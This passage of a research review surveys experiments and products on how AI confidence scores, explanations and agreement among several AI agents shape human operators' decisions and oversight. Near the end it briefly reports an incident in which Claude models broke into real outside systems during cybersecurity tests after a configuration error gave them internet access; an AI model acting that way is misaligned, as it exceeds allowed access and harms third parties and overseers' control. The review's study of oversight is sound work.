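When pilots saw the probability, they explored alternatives mainly for risky landings. Without it, they did so about equally often for safe and risky landings, even though they had access to the information behind the planner's estimates. Showing the probability also reduced how often they checked the weather and charts, from 62–65% of recommendations to 28–44%. Adding the reasons made almost no further difference to either behavior.

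The probability therefore directed the pilots' limited time toward the aircraft with the highest risk, as a designer would want, but the pilots were still dissatisfied with the risky recommendations. Sadler and colleagues suggest that pilots accepted the planner's estimate of the risk but did not trust it to have found the best alternative. Pilots could not tell from a figure of 55% whether the second-best airport was at, say, 54% or 20%, although they could find out by asking for other options.

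The reasons most clearly affected trust. Pilots rated their trust highest with the full explanation and lowest with the recommendation alone, and the overall difference between displays was statistically significant. Yet only two of the 12 pilots accepted every high-risk recommendation when they saw the reasons, compared with six when they saw the probability alone. The explanations may have given pilots grounds to disagree with particular choices, even as they came to trust the planner more. But the displays had no statistically significant overall effect on acceptance, and with 12 pilots this pattern could easily be due to chance.

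The planner always recommended the landing site that was best by its calculation, so the experiment could not show whether pilots became better at catching mistakes. By that calculation, pilots lost nothing by checking less, and those who rejected a recommendation always chose a worse site. But in interviews, pilots said they cared whether the airport had services for their airline, which was not among the main factors in the calculation. A pilot who rejected a recommendation for that reason might have been making a sensible choice.

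On this evidence, a single probability can guide an operator's attention about as well as the same probability with reasons. Whether it leads to equally good decisions is unknown, because the other simulations made different comparisons. McGuirl and Sarter compared updated confidence with a fixed reliability figure, and Conlon and colleagues compared a forecast with no forecast. Most of the experiments on the three-level model compared fuller displays with sparser ones, but no display showed only a confidence figure.

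A more decisive experiment would include wrong recommendations with high confidence, some of which an operator could catch by reading the reasons. Suppose the payments screen shows 95% for a restart, and the explanation includes "No backup is running". An operator who knows that the nightly backup has just started could reject the restart after reading that line. If the screen showed only the 95%, the same operator would have to think of the backup unprompted, and the high figure might make that less likely.

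## Experiments in which people see several AI systems agree or disagree

When four of five agents recommend a restart, the payments operator may go along with them because their agreement seems like evidence that a restart is right (informational conformity) or because overruling four agents feels uncomfortable (normative conformity). Experiments with several AI advisers have found signs of both. Agreement tends to make people accept both right and wrong advice, so whether their decisions improve depends largely on how often the advisers are right.

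### Panels of one, three and five advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested panels of AI advisers with 348 crowd workers. Each participant made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether a person in US census data from around 1994 earned more than $50,000, whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet their partner again. Participants first gave their own answer. They then read advice from one, three or five AI systems, one after another, each with a short explanation, and could change their answer.

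The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of questions about the data. Tsuchiya and Baba chose trees that were each right on 35 of the 50 cases (70%). The participants' own first answers were right 64% of the time.

Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. Final accuracy on the income task averaged 73.7% with three and 70.6% with one, and median accuracy on the dating task was 68% with three and 64% with one. Panel size made no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

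Tsuchiya and Baba take this as one sign of social conformity, because a majority vote should become more accurate as the panel grows. But that holds only if the advisers' errors are independent. The majority of three independent advisers who are each 70% accurate would be right 78% of the time, and the majority of five 84%. These trees all learned from the same 500 training cases, so their errors probably overlapped, and five trees may have provided little more information than three. The groups of about 30 people may also have been too small to show a modest gain from the larger panels.

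Panel size barely changed how often participants followed the advice, but agreement within the panel made a large difference. The table covers panels of three, and only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task and panel | Switched to the majority's answer | Switched when the majority was right | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Final answer right |
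|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 84% | 90% | 21% | 57% |
| Income, two to one | 44% | 46% | 60% | 51% |
| Reoffending, unanimous | 56% | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| Reoffending, two to one | 28% | 31% | 75% | 47% |
| Dating, unanimous | 63% | 59% | 32% | 57% |
| Dating, two to one | 35% | 37% | 65% | 48% |

Participants on the income task were almost twice as likely to switch answers when the panel was unanimous. When the whole panel was wrong, participants who had the right answer kept it only 21% of the time, compared with 60% when one adviser dissented.

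The display may not account for all of this. Tsuchiya and Baba randomly assigned people to panel sizes but did not control which cases split the panel. The panel split wherever the trees disagreed, probably on harder cases. On the income task, participants were already less confident about those cases before they saw any advice.

The five-adviser panels produced four-to-one splits like the one the payments operator sees. The figures are again the share of initial disagreements in which participants switched to the majority's answer.

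| Panel of five | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four to one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three to two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter made participants significantly less likely to switch answers on the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this as relief from the pressure to conform, but a dissenter didn't always help. On the reoffending task, participants accepted a correct four-to-one majority only 35% of the time, compared with 68% for a correct unanimous panel. They were no better at keeping their own correct answers, and their accuracy after an initial disagreement was 37% with one dissenter and 67% with none. On the income task, accuracy after an initial disagreement was 75% with one dissenter and 56% with none, but the difference was not statistically significant.

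Participants' accuracy rose on all three tasks after they saw advice from four-to-one panels. Three-to-two panels brought no significant gain in accuracy on any task, and they lowered participants' confidence on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to hesitation and confusion. There was also little to gain, because a three-to-two majority of independent advisers is only as reliable as one of them, so participants had to read five explanations to get about as much information as a single adviser would have given them.

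In a second study, 88 new participants saw panels of three advisers with face photographs, human names and a conversational tone. Their accuracy and switching did not differ significantly from those of people who saw the plain panel. Making the payments agents look less human is therefore unlikely to be enough to stop an operator from following them too readily.

### Whether it is a mistake to follow a unanimous panel

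Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous panels as overreliance, but they also report that it contributed to higher accuracy. After participants saw a unanimous panel of three, their accuracy rose significantly on the reoffending and dating tasks. Judged by average accuracy, following the panel was therefore sensible on those two tasks. It made little difference on the income task, probably because participants' first answers were already good.

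A panel of AI systems can be right most of the time without giving a person good reason to switch to its answer. As with a single adviser, the value of switching depends on how often the panel is right when the two disagree. Suppose a unanimous panel and a person working alone each answer 85 of the same 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Each is then right in half of their disagreements. Following the panel is no better than ignoring it, because most of its correct answers are to easy questions that the person also gets right.

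The income results look much like this. If q is the share of disagreements in which the panel was right, then:

share of final answers right = q × (share who switched when the panel was right) + (1 − q) × (share who kept their answer when the panel was wrong)

With the unanimous panel's figures of 57%, 90% and 21%, q is about 52%. This estimate is rough because the published figures are averages over participants who each had few such cases. But it suggests that participants who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel were right nearly half the time, yet switched to the panel's answer in most cases.

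Unanimity made participants switch more often without making them much better at choosing when to switch. When a unanimous panel disagreed with them on the income task, they switched to its answer 90% of the time if it was right and 79% of the time if it was wrong. For panels split two to one, the figures were 46% and 40%. An operator with the same habits would do well with a panel that is usually right when they disagree, but would be badly misled if the agents all relied on a broken monitoring feed.

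### Agreement that carries no information

People have some reason to follow agreement, since it is often real evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agreement is not real evidence. In the study, 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. An AI system gave them an overall verdict on each car. Half also saw two partial verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based on the car's specifications. Three automotive experts had decided the right answers.

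The researchers chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the two partial verdicts agreed or conflicted. An observer who knew this would have ignored whether they agreed.

| Partial verdicts | Display | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed | Partial verdicts too | 80.0% | 25.0% |
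| Conflicted | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted | Partial verdicts too | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed the AI more when they saw agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong, but seeing conflict changed almost nothing. Mishra and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They expected the display to help most when it revealed a conflict that the overall verdict had hidden.

Visible agreement still raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points. Participants accepted 9.2 points more of the right advice, which was 75% of all advice, and overrode 12.5 points less of the wrong advice, which was the other 25%. The first change raised accuracy by 6.9 points and the second lowered it by 3.1. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same changes in behavior would have lowered accuracy overall. Even with this AI, the display would do more harm than good if accepting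 a wrong recommendation were more than about 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one, as it might be when a restart can destroy a backup.

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, produced the two partial verdicts in separate calls and also produced the overall verdict. The partial verdicts were based on different evidence about each car, but they could share the model's assumptions and mistakes. Mishra and colleagues suspect that participants treated them as two independent appraisals, but did not test that explanation.

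Participants never learned the right answers, so they couldn't discover that agreeing verdicts were no more likely to be right. The experiment also can't show whether people would have used conflict as a warning if it had predicted errors. The results for wrong advice come from only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with conflicting ones, so they might differ with other cars.

Written explanations raised overall accuracy by about three points, mainly because people followed more of the right advice. They did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice, and Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that they helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Each explanation gave reasons for its own verdict, so participants who saw conflicting verdicts got reasons for each but no account of why the verdicts differed.

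### Opposition, dissent and gradual agreement in conversation

Agents that talk can put pressure on a person in ways that a list of verdicts does not. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents opposed the participant's view on one topic and supported it on the other. They presented the same arguments in the same order in every group, so the groups differed mainly in how many agents spoke.

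Participants moved an average of 0.51 points toward the agents' view on a six-point scale when three agents opposed them, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one, although participants felt more pressure to agree with five. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five opponents were too overbearing, but each group had only about 30 people, so the difference between three and five agents may be due to chance.

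The number of agents did not significantly affect how much participants said the agents' information had influenced them. Participants found the arguments convincing about as often with one agent as with five. Song and colleagues conclude that people may see agreement between AI agents as repetition rather than further evidence. If so, the agents created normative pressure but not informational conformity.

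Tsuchiya and Baba disagree, at least for questions with a right answer. One of their participants wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." In two of the six groups with several advisers, people who thought the AI more intelligent switched more often, while feeling pressure predicted switching in only one. These correlations are weak evidence, since the researchers tested many of them. But the kind of question plausibly matters, since a majority might be better evidence of whether a defendant reoffended than of whether self-driving cars should be legal.

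*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) compared three patterns of agreement over time. Its 127 participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values in a group chat with three agents built on GPT-4o. For some participants, all three agents argued against them throughout. For others, one agent argued against them and two supported them. For a third group, one agent argued against them at first, a second joined it in the third of four rounds, and the last joined in the fourth. Participants rated their opinion and their confidence before the chat and after each round.

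On factual claims, people who faced three opponents changed their opinions soonest and most, and their confidence rose quickly. People who faced one opponent changed their opinions least. When the agents converged gradually, confidence rose later but kept rising, and it ended about 0.77 standard deviations above that of people who had one opponent throughout. The effects on questions of value were smaller and less consistent.

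Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence. The payments operator might have the same impression if the count rose from three of five agents to four and then five. That impression would be reasonable if the last two agents had found new evidence, but not if they had only read the others' messages and agreed. Some participants did become suspicious when agents switched sides without explaining why, and some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men".

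Lee and Lee measured opinion change but not decision accuracy, so a participant who gave up a true belief under pressure from three agents would count the same as one who gave up a false belief. Participants with three opponents probably also read more opposing arguments than those with one, which could explain part of the effect. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the arguments the same.

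### Separate forecasts or one combined forecast

Public health forecasters also have to decide whether to show several predictions or combine them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published forecasts from many modeling teams, along with an ensemble forecast that combined them using their medians. Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff compared the two kinds of display in *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (*Decision*, July 2025).

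In the first of two experiments, 309 people advised hypothetical friends on whether to send their child to school. The friends were willing if new cases stayed below 300 per 100,000 people. One group saw ten separate forecasts, another saw only the ensemble forecast, and a third saw both. Every forecast, including the ensemble, showed a range of likely values.

| First display | Advised sending the child to school | Average width of the range people expected |
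|---|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 37.5% | 414 cases |
| Ensemble only | 49.0% | 256 cases |
| Both together | 55.4% | 305 cases |

People who saw only the separate forecasts expected more uncertainty and gave more cautious advice. Yang and colleagues attribute this to two forecasts with unusually high upper limits, which stood out on the chart but had little effect on the median. Their second experiment, in which 316 people gave advice about a flu vaccine, supports this explanation. Sorting the forecasts by range width made the outliers more prominent, and people expected a wider range of outcomes than when the order was random. Their advice did not change significantly, perhaps because more than 90% in every group recommended the vaccine.

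In the school experiment, the groups that had seen only one display then saw the other. The range that people expected narrowed to 296 cases for those who had started with the separate forecasts and widened to 403 for those who had started with the ensemble. But their advice hardly changed, with 36.5% of the first group and 47.1% of the second now in favor of school. The first display seems to have kept influencing their advice even after they revised their estimates.

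Yang and colleagues recommend showing both displays by default, so that people see both the combined prediction and the disagreement behind it. That is sensible, but the experiment can't show which advice was better, because neither answer was right or wrong. People who saw both displays from the start were the most willing to send the child to school, rather than falling between the other two groups.

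The payments agents could face the same choice when they estimate how long an outage will last. If four predict between two and five minutes and the fifth predicts an hour, the median is at most five minutes and doesn't show the outlier. Showing the operator all five estimates would make the hour hard to miss. Whether the operator should plan for an hour-long outage depends on why the fifth agent predicts one.

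In *Striking a Balance*, Zou, Wu and colleagues compared five levels of aggregation, from showing every forecast to showing a statistical summary, in two experiments with 695 and 389 people. One partly aggregated design helped participants predict future trends and left them less surprised by what happened. No design was best on all 14 measures, so the researchers advise designers to choose based on what they want to communicate.

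People also combine separate forecasts in different ways. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* reports two experiments with 500 people each. Many participants tried to average the forecasts by eye, while others picked one as the most likely and disregarded the rest. Some relied on features of the drawing that had no special meaning, such as the points where lines crossed. According to *More forecasts more decision problems* (2025), people who see several forecasts tend to decide conservatively. Operators who are shown every agent's estimate therefore have to combine the estimates themselves, and may do it badly.

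### The agreement score on its own

None of these experiments tested an agreement score on its own, such as "4 of 5 agents agree." Most showed people the individual advice behind the agreement. Tsuchiya and Baba required participants to identify the factors each adviser had emphasized before they could continue. Participants in the chat experiments read each agent's messages. An ensemble forecast combines the predictions into a single summary but doesn't show how far they agree.

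The used-car experiment comes closest, because Mishra and colleagues varied whether people could see that two assessments agreed while keeping the overall advice the same. But participants saw the two verdicts rather than a count of how many agreed, and both verdicts came from one system.

A bare count of agreeing agents might influence operators less than separate advisers do, because it doesn't repeat the same argument or make the operator feel outnumbered. Or it might influence them more, because it gives them no weak explanation to object to and no sign of what the dissenting agent found. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same recommendations with and without the count, and include cases in which a unanimous panel is wrong. The existing experiments give good reason to expect that people would respond to a high count, but they don't show how strongly.

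### Remedies for misleading agreement

One remedy is to show the operator which agents share a source. Lee and Lee propose marking agents that use the same tools, memory or data, and pointing out when several agents repeat the same evidence, but they did not test these labels. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research in which participants learned that extra sources should count only if they were independent, but still gave weight to agreement between sources that were not. An operator who reads "three agents use the same model" may likewise understand the warning and still be swayed by the number that agree. Adding the record of similar splits would spare the operator from working out how much to discount the agreement.

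Showing dissent has been tested more directly. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) describe three experiments in which 428, 516 and 336 people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from an AI. In the first two experiments, participants who always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers but rejected more of its right ones. In the first, where the second opinions came from other people, these participants also took longer to decide and were not significantly more accurate overall. In the second, the effects on reliance were similar whether the second opinion was labeled as coming from a person or from another AI.

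Lu and colleagues trace the problem to second opinions that disagree when the AI is right, and these can be common. Suppose an agent is right on 80 of 100 recommendations, and a second agent disputes 15% of the right ones and half of the wrong ones. An operator who rejects all 22 disputed recommendations will lose 12 right answers and avoid 10 wrong ones, even though the second agent is much more likely to dispute a wrong answer than a right one. The second opinion can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, or if the operator investigates disputed recommendations instead of rejecting them.

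In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues let participants decide when to ask for a second opinion. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is less certain than the others because the people who chose to ask may have differed from those who did not. Among everyone who had the option, the results were similar to those of the first two experiments, except that participants did not take longer to decide.

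A system could also delay showing agreement until the operator has formed a view. Lee and Lee propose this when opinions are converging quickly or confidence is rising, along with a short pause for reflection or a request for a reason, but they did not test these measures. Tsuchiya and Baba's panel experiment suggests that a delay has limits. Every participant answered before seeing any advice, but those on the income task still switched to the panel's answer in 84% of cases where a unanimous panel contradicted them. The experiment had no group that saw the advice immediately, so its results cannot show whether the delay reduced switching.

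Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the partial verdicts only when they conflict, so that people don't accept a wrong answer because they see the agents agree. This is also untested, and an operator who knows the rule will soon realize that a screen without a conflict warning means the agents agree. Their results also give little reason to think the warning would work by itself, since visible conflict had no effect on what people did.

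Some proposals would change how the agents work together as well as what the operator sees. Lee and Lee suggest preventing agents from changing their answers based only on other agents' opinions. A rising count would then be more likely to reflect new evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest letting the agents debate first, then showing the person either their consensus or a summary of the arguments on each side, but they warn that this could filter out disagreements the person needs to see. Neither pair tested these ideas.

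Some experimental evidence supports explaining conflicts between agents. In Narayanan and Feigh's *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (2025), people decided where to place food and a generator in a storm-struck city. Two AI agents each recommended a location for one resource and supplied a map that combined flooding with areas to avoid. For some participants, the two maps could contradict each other. Half the participants were told whether the agents were consistent with each other and how this affected their maps.

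People who understood the agents in this way made better decisions over time without taking longer, and they reported less effort. They also judged each agent's competence more accurately when the agents conflicted. People without the explanation were more vigilant, but this did not make up for what they didn't know.

The researchers built the conflict into this experiment, so they could describe its cause before the task began. A payments company will rarely know in advance why its agents will disagree, but its software could record which checks each agent has run. The screen could then show that Agent 5 had looked for a running backup and the other four had not.

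## What operators ask for and what working systems show

People with operational experience want agents that report their progress, explain their reasoning and warn when they can't handle a problem. Several commercial products already display confidence ratings or mark where AI models agree. Their makers have published very little on whether these features help customers make better decisions.

### What military experts want from an agent

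In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues (2023) surveyed 12 employees of their company, Sonalysts, who had military backgrounds and command-and-control experience. They intended the survey to guide the design of a simulated environment for studying teams of people and AI agents.

One open question asked respondents what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Three wanted to understand the agent's decision logic, two mentioned a history of good performance, and two wanted the agent to signal when a problem was "out of bounds". One wanted it to hand such problems back to a person smoothly. McCarthy and colleagues grouped the last two requests as indications of the agent's confidence in its performance, but neither is a request for a percentage. An out-of-bounds warning may be more useful than a percentage in unfamiliar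 situations, where an agent's past calibration is the poorest guide.

The 12 respondents also used a five-point scale to rate features that the researchers proposed. The average ratings were 4.67 for notifying teammates of progress and changes of state, 4.50 for accepting guidance as priorities change, and 4.25 for warning teammates about conditions in which the agent is likely to fail. The sample is too small for the order to mean much, but all three ratings are high. They fit the view that operators need observability and directability as well as a forecast of success.

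The survey respondents had little or no experience with autonomous agents. They knew systems such as recommender software and car safety features, and several doubted that agents could be reliable teammates. Their answers are a reasonable guide to what operators will look for on a screen, but not to what will help them. The survey's top-rated feature was much like Skraaning and Jamieson's displays of an agent's activity, which did not help nuclear plant crews meet their goals.

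### Confidence ratings in coding agents

Devin, a coding agent, has a rating much like the one on the payments operator's screen. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced a green, yellow or red rating, which Devin gives at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. If the rating isn't green, Devin asks clarifying questions that the developer can answer to raise it, whereas a bare 82% gives an operator nothing to act on.

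According to Cognition, tasks with a green rating were twice as likely as those with a red one to end in a merged pull request, a proposed code change that the developers accept. The company gave no sample size, no result for yellow and no underlying rates. How well the ratings separate merged from unmerged tasks depends partly on those rates. If developers merged 80% of green tasks and 40% of red ones, with equal numbers of each, the AUROC would be 0.71. If they merged 20% and 10%, it would be 0.60, and four out of five green tasks would not be merged.

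The ratio is also hard to interpret because the people who decide what to merge may have seen the rating. Developers might check a green change less strictly, which would make the rating look better than it is, or let Devin attempt only the most promising red tasks, which would make it look worse. Cognition does not say which of a session's several ratings it used, and a rating given after the developer has answered questions reflects more information than the first one.

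Merges are an imperfect measure of success. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* calls its use of merges "slightly lossy", because a session can produce useful work even if developers reject every pull request. Merges can also overstate success, since a merged change may contain a bug that nobody finds for weeks.

Devin can now rate a whole backlog of tasks before it writes any code. According to Cognition, green means Devin can handle the task autonomously, yellow means it has specific questions, and red means the task is best given to a human engineer. Devin posts the rating on each task with the relevant files, a step-by-step plan and any open questions. This covers much more of what the military experts asked for than a color alone would.

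But a customer can also set up a green label to start a second session that carries out the plan. The label then acts as permission, and nobody has to read the plan first, even if a mistake would be serious. Even a developer who is watching may have little time to read it. In Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, Devin by default waits thirty seconds for feedback before it proceeds, though the user can make it wait for approval. A developer can notice the label's color in that time but can hardly check a detailed plan against the code.

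The twofold difference, from May 2025, seems to be the only figure Cognition has published on how the ratings relate to success. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that developers had merged hundreds of thousands of Devin's pull requests by November of that year. The company should therefore have enough cases to publish a success rate for each color and update it whenever the agent changes.

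Other examples are at an earlier stage. GitLab's *Plan readiness scoring* (2026) outlines a score for plans that the company's coding agent would carry out, but leaves open how to calculate it, where to show it and whether it should block work. Possible inputs include completed template sections and acceptance criteria. These measure completeness, but a complete plan can still rest on a wrong diagnosis. In OpenAI's *Confidence scoring and skill hardening with Codex* (2026), Bryant McCombs, a user of the company's coding agent, describes a homemade confidence score for the agent's outputs. This suggests some demand for such scores, but one user's account cannot show how accurate they are.

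### Products that mark agreement between models

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched a consensus display called Model Council in February 2026. According to the launch description in Product Hunt's *Model Council in Perplexity*, it runs a question through three models at once, and a synthesizer merges the results, "highlighting consensus and conflicts for a higher-confidence answer". AiNews gives Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 as examples of the models, and reports that the synthesizer is itself a model that resolves conflicts and writes a single answer. CIOL points out that the feature saves users from switching between models and comparing the answers themselves.

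"Higher-confidence" could mean that the answer is more likely to be right or only that the user feels surer. Agreement between models is limited evidence that the answer is right, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Models that search the web may also agree because they read the same page. The synthesizer can also misjudge whether two differently worded passages make the same claim. When it resolves a conflict, the user receives one more model's opinion about which of the others is right.

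Researcher, Microsoft's Copilot agent for writing research reports, has an experimental feature also called Model Council. It gives the same question to a GPT agent and a Claude agent, keeps both reports in full, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what each contributes. A user who doubts the summary can check it against the reports. With only two agents there is no majority, so when they disagree, the user has to work out which one is right.

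Neither Perplexity's launch description nor Microsoft's instructions include data on user decisions. It would help to know how often users accept a claim when the models agree, how often such claims are right, and whether users open the separate answers when the models conflict. Without such data, the best guide is the experimental finding that people readily follow unanimous advisers even when the advisers are wrong.

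### Uncertainty across models, software and interface

A rating or a vote count combines many sources of doubt that call for different responses. Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, sort these sources for a system of language-model agents that helps clinicians interpret heart ultrasound scans of patients from infancy to old age. The table gives some of their examples.

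| Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | A model trained on adults reports 95% confidence in a child's diagnosis |
| Data | A new ultrasound machine gives higher readings on average, so an agent reports too many abnormal findings |
| Communication between agents | One agent treats a heart rate of 140 as an emergency, while another knows that it is normal for a newborn |
| Running software | The system switches between adult and pediatric models during operation |
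| Interpretation by people | "Increased chamber size" means different things at different ages |

One proposal is for the system to keep a record of each uncertainty from the moment it detects it. Confidence is one of ten entries in the record. Others include the evidence, the risk, the decisions affected, and the earlier uncertainties that led to this one. The system tries to reduce the uncertainty, for example by collecting more data, and calls in a person if the risk stays too high. If someone decides to go ahead despite the remaining doubt, the system records that too.

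When the system calls in a person, the interface has to show the recommendation, the unresolved uncertainties, the evidence for and against, the system's assumptions, and the possible consequences of acting or not acting. In one example, the system flags a newborn whose blood vessel near the heart may not have closed after birth, with a score of 0.72 because blood flow measurements are missing. The score is a reason for the clinician to be careful, and the explanation also suggests getting the measurements next. The payments operator could use a doubtful figure in the same way if it came with a reason such as "no reading from the backup server".

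According to the abstract, the framework made diagnostic reasoning more reliable and problems easier to diagnose, but the paper reports no measurements, such as error rates with and without the framework or a test with cardiologists. The paper is best read as a detailed design. A clinician could find the full list of uncertainties takes too long to read.

*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) concerns nuclear plants, where several agents and operators would share a chat room while conditions keep changing. An agent that has timed out may still appear to be present, and the others may take its silence for agreement, which is a problem for any agreement score. Hildebrandt therefore proposes that an agent with nothing to add send a "pass" message with the reason, for instance that the question is outside its role or that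 the evidence is insufficient.

On the payments screen, "4 of 5 agents agree" could mean that the fifth agent disagreed, timed out or found too little evidence to judge. The votes could also be out of date if the agents cast them before the latest alarm. Hildebrandt recommends time-stamping the evidence and keeping unresolved disagreements in every summary. Hildebrandt's paper is also a design paper and doesn't include an experiment.

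### A summary that opens into detail

In *DiLLS*, Sheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a display that lets developers start from a summary and open the details behind it. The top layer lists the agents' plans and shows which actions they completed, failed or never started, and where they made progress. Clicking on an action opens a list of the operations within it, and each operation leads to the original log.

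Twelve developers each examined two failed runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs four others. They had 20 minutes per run, and used DiLLS for one run and only the chronological log for the other. Three developers examined each run with each display.

| Result | Log only | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence in own findings (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |
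| Share of failures that all three people found | 20% | 58% |
| Share of failures that only one person found | 50% | 17% |

The advantage was clearest for bad plans and skipped actions, which are hard to spot in a long log because a developer has to compare entries that are far apart. But Sheng and colleagues had no answer key, so some of the additional "failures" may not have been real, and the higher confidence may have been unjustified. The developers may have agreed more closely because they were more accurate, or because the summary led them all to the same places.

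The summary can be wrong because it relies partly on the agents' own judgments of their progress. One participant saw that the system had recorded progress after changing its plan, although the agents had only found the same article again and still failed to extract the information. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had not fully accounted for their earlier attempts. A progress indicator without those details would have misled her. This is a single case, but it shows why an operator needs a way to check a summary.

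The study supports using a layered summary rather than a raw log. It does not show that the summary is better than a confidence score, because nobody saw one. The developers also knew that each run had failed and could examine it afterwards, whereas an operator has to notice the failure while the agents are still working.

Such a display should also report separately whether the agents are succeeding and whether they are staying within bounds. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A forecast of success in the tests would not have covered the risk of the models breaking into real systems.

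### Records that would show whether a display helps

The evidence from working systems is very thin. Cognition's ratio is the only field result here that links a displayed confidence rating to outcomes, and it does not show whether developers decided better because they saw the rating. To find out, a company would need to keep at least these records for every recommendation:

- the score, the agreement count and any reasons on the screen when the operator decided, with the version of each agent
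- whether the operator accepted, changed or overrode the recommendation, and how long that took
- what happened afterwards, including side effects and broken rules

Comparing confidence scores with outcomes shows whether the scores are accurate, and comparing them with overrides shows whether operators respond to them. Checking whether operators override the right recommendations requires all three. If 60 of 100 recommendations marked 60% would succeed and an operator overrides 30 of the 100 at random, the overrides would catch about 12 of the 40 failures. An operator who caught 25 would add much more, with the same 30% override rate.

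When an operator overrides a recommendation, nobody carries it out, so its outcome is usually unknown. A software team can sometimes test the rejected change in a copy of the system. After an outage, engineers can often establish the cause and judge whether a rejected restart would have worked, although that judgment is less certain than an observed outcome.

Some products already collect part of this. A feature that Cognition (2026) added in November shows whether developers fixed, rejected or ignored the findings of its automated code reviewer, though a rejected finding may still have been correct. Cognition also has a "shadow mode" in which its automatic approver posts verdicts on code changes without approving them. A team can compare these verdicts with its own decisions before it lets the software approve anything. The comparison would be more reliable if reviewers could not see the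 verdict until they had decided.

Hildebrandt suggests testing operators as well as outcomes. The test would ask an operator returning to an active room after an absence to identify the plant's status, the unresolved issues, the evidence and the decisions that need a person. The payments company could run the same test with recordings of old outages and compare operators who see only the score with those who can also open the details.

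Logs alone cannot isolate the effect of a confidence display, since companies often introduce one together with a better agent. A company could instead show the score on a random half of recommendations and compare the results. An 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 10% to 5% of recommendations would require about 430 recommendations with the score and 430 without. The same chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% would require about 6,700 of each. Cognition could probably run such a trial with its ordinary traffic, but a payments company that has a few serious outages a year would have to pool its records with other companies or use a simulator.
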